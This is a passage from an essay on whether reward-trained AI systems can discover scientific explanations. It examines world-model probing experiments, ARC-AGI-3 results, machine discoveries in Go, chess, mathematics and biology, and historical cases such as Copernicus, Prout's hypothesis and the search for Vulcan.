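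Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and 10 of the forces on it, and had to predict the remaining forces. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, though all three language models can state Newton's law when asked. They are reasoning models, which companies usually train partly by reward, but the experiment included no versions without that training. The models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

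The same study found a similar result in Othello. Models trained on lists of moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect boards allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The models seem to have learned only as much about the board as their task required. What they learned still helped with other tasks. With a little further training, a transformer that had learned from games could tell which player had more pieces on the board with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for one without that earlier training.

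### How a network came to compute forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own symbol, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well despite its own small errors.

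What the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues measured how well a probe could recover the planet's ellipse and the force from the network, using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit. With 100 positions, the probe recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). They call the 100-position network Keplerian, because it seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, and the two-position network Newtonian.

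Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. If $x_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $a$ is its acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, then approximately

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

A planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units that make its acceleration towards the sun equal to 1. In a time step of 0.2, it moves from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199). If it kept going in a straight line, it would reach (0.960, 0.397) after another step. Adding the sun's pull gives (0.921, 0.389), which agrees with the true position to three decimal places.

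The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, since a long record helps average out noise. A company that rewarded networks for accurate prediction would therefore have kept the one that fits ellipses and discarded the one that computes forces. This is good evidence for Deutsch's claim that predictive success cannot substitute for explanation, at least when all the tests resemble the training data. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian networks would perform better in situations unlike any in their training.

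The second network's result falls short of discovering Newton's mechanics. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more, and they had to know about forces to look for them in the network. The network also does not produce an explicit law. Every planet in the data orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass.

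Neither experiment required the model to act. An agent rewarded for steering a spacecraft would benefit more from representing forces than a model that only predicts the motion of planets, because firing the engine would take the spacecraft off any ellipse the agent had fitted to its path. The theorems about world models also suggest this, since they concern agents that pursue many goals or cope with interventions. Training such an agent and probing it for a representation of forces would be a fairer test of the reward account.

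### Letting the model choose the experiments

In NewtonBench, Tianshi Zheng and colleagues (2025) had language models run simulated experiments to discover physical laws. They altered familiar laws, for example by changing how a force depends on distance, so that a model could not recall the answer. The model chose the settings for each experiment, received the measurements and had to state the law. The best models found many of the simpler laws, but did much worse when the system was more complicated or the measurements were slightly noisy. Being able to run code sometimes hurt the stronger models, because they stopped exploring and settled for a formula that fitted fairly well.

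Models trained to reason did much better than those without such training. Because that training relies heavily on reward, this is some evidence that reward makes models better at finding unfamiliar laws. But reasoning models also write far more before they answer, and they differ from the others in ways besides reward. A cleaner comparison would train copies of one base model with and without reward and give each copy the same number of experiments.

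A formula for an altered force is also only part of an explanation. Someone who finds that a force is inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5 knows how it behaves but not why. Newton never claimed to know what caused gravity either, but he did explain why the tides rise and why the planets move in ellipses.

*DiG-bench* (2026) tests discovery with text games instead of physics. It compares models' play with and without the rules supplied. A model that wins only when given the rules can use them but has trouble finding them.

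### Games with unknown rules and goals

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which François Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the objects are, what the keys do or what counts as winning. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one game in which small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to work out this rule by clicking.

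The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to stop remembered knowledge from helping players. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and agents with goals. Each game has to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games rests on this standard, which does not require that a typical person can solve them.

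The scoring penalises players who need many actions. If a typical successful person completes a level in $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, the system scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. Taking ten times as many actions as a person earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5. A system that completes the first two levels, using twice as many actions as a person each time, scores 0.25 on each and (1 + 2) × 0.25 / 15 = 5 per cent on the game.

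At the release, as rescored in April, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.50 per cent. The table follows the best results since then, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the running list in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
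| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier turns and used OpenAI's method of condensing long conversations. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97 per cent in November. The list of results does not name the harness, but its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 suggests that it includes runs with providers' own features.

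Memory accounts for much of the improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. A person who forgot the reason for each move after making it would also struggle to work out the rules.

The format of the games may have been another obstacle. *DiG-bench* includes text versions of the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being given the rules. Its preview version had scored 0.40 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March. The comparison is rough, because the public games are easier than the ones used for scoring, the text versions are not exact copies, and *DiG-bench* did not measure efficiency against humans as ARC-AGI-3 does. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was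 not the limiting factor, since Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game with a specially built harness. But the model still scored 0 on another game with the same harness, so this shows only that it could perceive some of the games well enough.

Skill at static puzzles does not guarantee success on ARC-AGI-3 either. In ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, the solver sees a few worked examples of a transformation and must complete the next one. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. It is hard to tell whether the model cannot find ARC-AGI-3's rules or cannot keep track of what it has found.

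### Whether finding a hidden rule is explaining

A program can make progress in these games without anything like an explanation. It can record every position it reaches and keep trying actions it has not yet tried there. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) applied this approach to an early version of the test. The rules of that version allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game, enough for extensive trial and error. The current scoring gives almost no credit for winning this way.

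With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes recorded where the objects were, how they interacted, and which changes to make in what order. Thinking does not count as an action, so Astra may have considered many possibilities before each move. But it needed a model of the game good enough to reject most of them, so it is at least what Dennett would call a Popperian creature.

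Astra sometimes tested its model of the game too. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, Astra built a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for fighting the guards, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Developers have built this kind of testing into some harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Retrodict, which lets the AI act on a guessed rule only if the rule reproduces everything recorded so far, and another called Tycho, whose world model has to survive attempts to falsify it. Tycho's developers report a score of 100 per cent on the public games, but a system can also score 100 per cent on those games by replaying what people did.

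The rule of the patterned tiles is a small explanation in Deutsch's sense. It describes a relation between tiles that the player cannot work out from any one screen, and it explains why one arrangement completes the level and another does not. It is also fairly hard to vary, because a player who swapped "match" and "differ" would get the next level wrong. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to come up with the rule without being told what kind of thing to look for, whereas the children in the blicket experiments already knew.

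It is still far from a scientific theory. The designers built the games from a short list of basic ideas, made sure people could finish them in about twenty minutes, and gave each one a fixed goal. A player can assume the game has a solution and the first level is meant to teach something about it. A physicist has no such help and may spend years on a question that turns out to be the wrong one. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended.

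Training on similar games might also account for some of the improvement. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that training on similar tasks raised scores on the two earlier tests, whether or not companies intended it. In one check, Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt contained only the numbers and did not mention the tests. The foundation made the scored games unlike the public ones to keep such training from raising scores, but outsiders cannot see what a company has trained on.

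It is also unclear how much of Astra's ability comes from reward. Testing a version of the same model without reward training, on the same games and with the same memory, would help to answer that. Even so, the speed of the improvement is evidence against the view that current methods could not produce a system that works out unfamiliar rules for itself. The games did not test whether these methods can produce a system that finds its own problems, because the designers supplied all the problems.

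### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that he would train an AI system only on knowledge from up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would call it an AGI. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, describes the same test and thinks today's models would probably fail it.

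Hassabis's laboratory became known for reinforcement learning, yet his standard is close to Deutsch's. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes him as wanting systems that propose their own scientific conjectures as well as prove existing ones. He also asks whether a program that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented the game. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says that solving somebody else's conjecture is not enough.

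Marking the test would be difficult. By 1911 astronomers had known for decades that Newton's theory did not quite work for Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory allows (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it, the kind of guess that had already led him to Neptune. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested instead that gravity might fall off slightly faster than the square of the distance. If the force is proportional to $1/r^{2+\varepsilon}$, the closest point moves forward on each orbit by approximately

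$$\pi\varepsilon \text{ radians}$$

Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00000016 gives 43 arcseconds.

Hall's theory would pass a test that only checked its prediction for Mercury, because Hall chose $\varepsilon$ to fit the discrepancy. He could have fitted a different discrepancy just as easily. In general relativity, the shift follows from the mass of the sun and the size and shape of the orbit, and there is nothing to adjust. An examiner would need to recognise this difference in a theory that might not look like Einstein's. That would take an expert's judgement, because there is no agreed measure of how hard a theory is to vary.

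With a 1911 cutoff, the system could also learn several of Einstein's own guesses from his papers. He had published special relativity in 1905, and by 1911 he had argued that gravity slows clocks and bends light. An earlier cutoff would exclude these guesses but leave less text to learn from, so the system might fail only because the model was weak.

In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text written before 1931. Later material was hard to keep out because old books can have modern introductions or wrong dates, and the model still learned something about the Second World War. A similar leak would ruin an Einstein test, because a single footnote about curved space could reveal the answer.

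Michael Hla has tried something closer to the test, with a smaller model trained on text from before 1900. When he described the results of famous later experiments, the model sometimes produced part of the right idea, for example that light comes in definite amounts of energy. These partial ideas were far from a theory, and Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly. He had also chosen which experiments to describe, knowing which ones had mattered. Einstein, by contrast, had to notice for himself that a man falling off a roof would not feel his own weight, and guess that this was a clue about gravity.

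## Cases of discovery by machines and in the history of science

Einstein chose his own problem and had to judge for himself whether he was making progress. In the best-known discoveries by machines, people chose the problem and usually also supplied the test for a good answer. These are still real discoveries, but the human contribution affects which of the two accounts they support.

The table compares eight cases. In each one, a program produced many candidates, such as moves, proofs or DNA patterns, and something then selected among them.

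| Case | Who posed the problem | What produced candidates | What judged them | Where reward entered | Whether an explanation came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 (2016) | The rules of Go | A network trained on human games, then on self-play | Search, a value network and the game itself | Wins and losses in self-play | Only from human players, afterwards |
| Chess concepts from AlphaZero (2023) | Researchers | AlphaZero's play | A second network, then grandmasters solving puzzles | Results of self-play | Examples, but nothing in words |
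| AlphaProof (2024) | Olympiad organisers | A language model proposing proof steps | The proof checker Lean | Training on proofs it found | Formal proofs |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Researchers | Language models rewriting programs | A scoring program | Choosing which programs to build on | Programs and constructions, mostly without reasons |
| GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems (2026) | Paul Erdős and other mathematicians | A language model with tools | Lean | The model's earlier training | Proofs and counterexamples |
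| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (2026) | Mostly mathematicians, but unclear for some | An unreleased language model | Lean for some, people for others | The model's earlier training | Proofs, some of them unreadable |
| Claude's enzyme system (2026) | Anthropic's scientists, in broad terms | About 950 Claude agents | The agents, then laboratory experiments | The model's earlier training | Not yet |
| AI agents doing AI research (2026) | Researchers with unpublished papers | Claude agents | Those researchers | The model's earlier training | None that the researchers accepted |

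### Moves that nobody taught

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone on the fifth line, farther from the edge than professionals thought wise for that kind of move. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against itself. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, the network that predicted human moves gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because its search and its learned estimate of who was winning both favoured it. This fits Sutton's view of discovery well, since a program that only imitated people would almost never have played the move and would have had no way to determine that it was good.

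People can also find improbable good moves. In the fourth game, Lee played one to which AlphaGo had assigned a similarly low probability. AlphaGo then evaluated the position incorrectly and lost.

AlphaGo produced no explanation for move 37. Professional players studied the game afterwards and worked out how the stone helped AlphaGo's position across the board. They could then use the idea in their own games.

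In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts. They defined a concept as a pattern that separates the network's activity along the continuation it chose from its activity along continuations it rejected. They kept a concept only if a second network could learn it from example positions and it was not already common in human games.

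Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, but the study suggests that reward alone led AlphaZero to knowledge that the best human players lacked but could learn.

Deutsch could accept this fairly easily. The grandmasters learned from examples, as an apprentice learns from a master who cannot say what he is doing. If they learned why the moves work, they had to guess the reason themselves. The study is good evidence that reward can create new practical understanding, at least in chess, and it gives people material for explanations.

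### Problems with an automatic check

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. In 2024, after people translated the problems into Lean, it solved three of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. It learned from proofs it found for many millions of formal statements. On the hardest problems, it also generated variants and learned from trying to prove them.

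Creating variants of a problem is a modest step towards a machine that sets its own problems. Mathematicians often try an easier case first when they are stuck. But AlphaProof used its variants to help answer a question somebody else had set, so they resemble the subgoals of a chess player who only wants to win.

AlphaEvolve (2025) needs only a program that scores each candidate, not a proof. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a piece of code, the scoring program runs the result, and AlphaEvolve keeps the better versions to change further. One of its results is a faster way to multiply certain matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, and in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes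 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve uses the score only to select which programs to keep, never to retrain the language models, so it is an example of Campbell's variation and selective retention without reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The variation is also far from blind, since the Gemini models have learned from a vast amount of human code.

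Many of AlphaEvolve's results come with little explanation of why they are true. For example, it found an arrangement in eleven dimensions in which 593 spheres touch a central sphere of the same size. The previous record was 592. Anyone can check the list of coordinates, but it doesn't show why 593 is possible or whether 594 is.

Other machine results have more of what Deutsch calls reach, the ability of an explanation to solve problems it was not created for. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved mathematicians' long-held belief that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best for the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, not built for mathematics, and that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

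Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems. A table of answers cannot be reused like that, so this later work is some of the best evidence that a machine has produced an explanation and not just a correct result.

The mathematical results make it hard to argue that training can only select among ideas people already had. The tools used in these proofs were developed by people, but so were most of the tools in Newton's theory before he used them. Deutsch's stronger arguments are that someone else posed the questions the machines answered, and that a proof can be checked in a way that a theory of dark matter cannot.

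### A fixed list of hard problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems of widely varying difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how often AI systems can solve the serious ones. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 that nobody had solved by August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a person who solved any of them could publish the result in a high-level journal.

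Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, without internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. When Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra and larger budgets, the total rose to five. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, but others in only one of three attempts.

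By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of the solutions came in a single release by OpenAI. That is remarkable progress in about two months on problems that experts had picked for their difficulty.

Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. The proof of the unit distance result took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that wasn't yet in Lean's library. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money before it finishes writing the proof in Lean.

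### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The October release covered far more of mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems computers can approximately solve.

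Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) tallied OpenAI's claims in their paper *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the 372 groups of results equal about 9 per cent of that number. OpenAI claims a full solution for 63 per cent of the 372 and a special case for another 27 per cent. The company published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so these figures do not translate directly into a success rate.

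Mathematicians have checked only part of this. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, and it revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

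In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results, or roughly 156 of the 372, had a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) puts the share at about a third. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

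People still have to check that a Lean proof proves the statement mathematicians care about, and that it matches the proof in the paper. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the statement was the right one. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof and the paper in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

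Checking proofs is becoming much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November a similar job took 30 hours. So a computer may soon check most of the manuscripts. That would settle whether the proofs are correct but would not make them easier to understand.

Some machine-generated proofs are very hard to understand. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Popper's example of objective knowledge without a knower was a book of logarithms produced by a computer. A correct proof that nobody can follow is similar, but it contains an argument as well as a result, so somebody may yet learn something from it.

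OpenAI claimed on 26 October, among other things, that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Physicists already assume that it is, because its predictions match experiments, so a proof would be valuable to them largely for the reasons it gives. But OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof, and five physicists are deciding what to do with it.

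It is also unclear who posed some of the questions in the October manuscripts. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked about this.

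If they are right, that matters more to this dispute than the number of theorems, because Deutsch holds that thinkers find problems and trained programs do not. But a model could also produce a very specific question by failing at a general one and keeping the part it could prove. Mathematicians do this too, though usually with some idea of why the part is worth having. We would need the prompts and the discarded attempts to know which happened, and OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

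### When people have to judge

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced a finding by its Claude agents in DNA data. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, and they first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. Next to one enzyme's gene, an agent noticed a long row of regularly spaced repeats. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that Claude then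 counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists did the laboratory work, which showed that the cell copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA.

Nobody had written a program that scores how interesting a stretch of DNA is. The agent picked out a pattern that raised a question, which is closer to finding a problem than anything AlphaProof or AlphaEvolve did. But neither Claude nor anyone else knows what the system does, so in Popper's schema this is a new problem without a tentative theory.

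A scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputes that the finding was Claude's alone. According to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story carried by the Irish Times, he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work.

Outsiders can't tell from the finding itself whether that research somehow reached the agents. If it did, the agents may have retrieved the idea rather than conceived it; otherwise, they independently found what specialists had already found, which would still show an impressive ability.

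Other biologists disputed the importance of the claim. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) quotes a widely shared post by one of them, who wrote that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed, but Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Nobody has yet explained the finding, and its importance will depend on the explanation.

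In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the agents' skill depended on automatic checks, although two cases are a small sample and researchers may judge work on their own questions harshly. It is easy to reward an agent for working code because a program either runs or crashes, but there is no such test for whether an experiment answers the question that prompted it. Better models may do better, and the Claude agents that noticed the DNA repeats did so without such a test.

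### What selected successes cannot show

Companies choose which results to announce, so a list of discoveries is weak evidence of how often the method works. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of 4,000 open problems, it will solve about 40, and its maker can truthfully announce 40 breakthroughs. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

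The cost per solved problem can be much higher when failed attempts are counted. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the computing needed to find the solutions for ten results from August would cost roughly $2,000 altogether, or $200 each. In Epoch AI's test, Astra's successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Most of that difference comes from failed attempts. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures are not directly comparable, because the problems were different and Epoch AI's figure includes the cost of writing proofs in Lean.

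A success also doesn't show that an idea was new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Bloom explained that "open" in his catalogue meant only that he did not know of a solution. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results from August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

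If the decisive idea was already in a paper, the case is better evidence about pre-training and search than about whether reward can produce an idea. The results still have value, since people also build on one another's work.

These successes also cannot show what reward contributed, because nobody has published the same attempts by a copy of the model without reward training. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) fairly calls the best individual results an existence proof, since they refute the claim that no machine can make a significant contribution to mathematics. Estimating how often machines can do so requires a list of problems fixed in advance, like Bloom's.

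### Whether good theories look good when they are new

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed both Sutton and Deutsch, argues that science in general lacks the quick check that makes mathematics and programming suitable for training by reward. Many people expect AI to be especially good at science because experiments can test theories, but Patel argues that the test may take decades or centuries and that a better theory may at first predict no better than its rival. This makes it hard to train a program to make conceptual breakthroughs by rewarding it for them.

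His main example is Copernicus, who argued in 1543 that the earth goes round the sun. If the earth moves, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year, an effect called parallax. Friedrich Bessel first measured this convincingly in 1838, 295 years later.

Patel says that Copernicus's model predicted planetary positions less accurately than Ptolemy's ancient earth-centred model. The historian Owen Gingerich, in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), compared almanacs based on the two and found errors of about the same size. He also found that the story of astronomers adding many extra circles to Ptolemy's model over the centuries is largely a legend. The similar accuracy does little harm to Patel's argument, because a program rewarded for accurate predictions in 1543 would still have had no good reason to switch to Copernicus's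 model.

There were other reasons to prefer his theory. Mars sometimes seems to move backwards in the sky. On Copernicus's theory, this has to happen whenever the earth overtakes it, whereas Ptolemy needed a separate circle to produce the effect. The theory also fixes the sizes of the orbits. Venus never appears more than about 46 degrees from the sun, so if both planets move in circles, its distance from the sun is

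$$\sin 46^\circ \approx 0.72$$

times the earth's. In Ptolemy's model, one could make Venus's whole system of circles larger or smaller without changing any prediction of where it appears. Copernicus himself wrote in his preface that nobody could move one part of his system without throwing the rest into confusion. That is very close to Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary.

In 1588 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published a model in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth. It gives the same apparent motions and relative distances as Copernicus's system, and it also accounts for the phases of Venus that Galileo saw in 1610. Patel points out that anyone who insisted on a decisive observation of parallax would have had to wait until 1838 to reject Tycho's model.

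The English astronomer James Bradley found direct evidence of the earth's motion in 1729. He discovered that stars shift by up to about 20 arcseconds over the year because the earth is moving across the path of their light. But most astronomers had already rejected Tycho's model by then, largely because it conflicted with a better explanation, as Deutsch would expect. Newton's theory explained why planets orbit the sun, and it made no sense in that theory for something as massive as the sun to circle the earth.

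### A refuted theory and a missing planet

In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Many measured weights were close to whole numbers, but chlorine's was about 35.5. According to Patel, Prout's supporters first blamed impurities, then suggested that the true unit was a fraction of a hydrogen atom. Better measurements put chlorine at 35.46, which made the fit worse.

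The answer came about a century after Prout. Chlorine atoms come in two kinds, called isotopes, with weights close to 35 and 37, and chemists could not separate them by ordinary chemical reactions. About 76 per cent are the lighter kind, so the average is roughly

$$(0.76 \times 35) + (0.24 \times 37) \approx 35.5$$

Prout's idea was much nearer the truth than the careful measurements suggested. It was not exactly right, because nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons, and their weights are slightly off whole numbers.

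Whether a reward would have eliminated Prout's idea depends on how the reward was defined. A score that rejected any theory with a clear exception would have eliminated it early. But in 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the odds were about a thousand to one against the atomic weights being so close to whole numbers by accident. A score that gave credit for explaining most of this pattern would have kept the idea. Someone would have had to choose between these scores before anyone knew about isotopes.

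The planets Neptune and Vulcan are a harder test, because the same astronomer made the same kind of guess about both. Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. In September 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that place. Patel says that Le Verrier had calculated Neptune's mass and orbit, but he got both quite wrong. He put the planet about 36 times as far from the sun as the earth is, when the true figure is 30, and estimated its mass at nearly twice the true value. His method still gave the right direction for Neptune in the years around its discovery.

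In 1859, Urbain Le Verrier guessed that an unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer thought he had already seen it cross the sun, and others reported sightings during an eclipse in 1878. But Vulcan did not exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit took Einstein's new theory of gravity.

Given the evidence in 1859, it was reasonable to look for Vulcan. Patel adds that when the search failed, a loyal Newtonian could always propose a smaller planet or a cloud of dust, and finding either would have been a triumph. He concludes that people often can't tell at the time whether they are rescuing a good theory or patching a bad one. He takes much of this from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, who judged whole research programmes by whether their changes led to new discoveries.

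In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the quantum computing researcher Michael Nielsen makes a similar point about the experiments of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in the 1880s, which gave a very clear result without making it clear what to conclude. Physicists thought that light was a wave in an invisible substance called the ether, and Michelson and Morley looked for the ether wind that the earth's motion should produce. They found none. Nielsen says that this ruled out some theories of the ether but not others, and that it was not decisive for Einstein, contrary to the usual story that it refuted the ether and led him to special relativity. Nielsen adds that Michelson believed in the ether to the end of his life.

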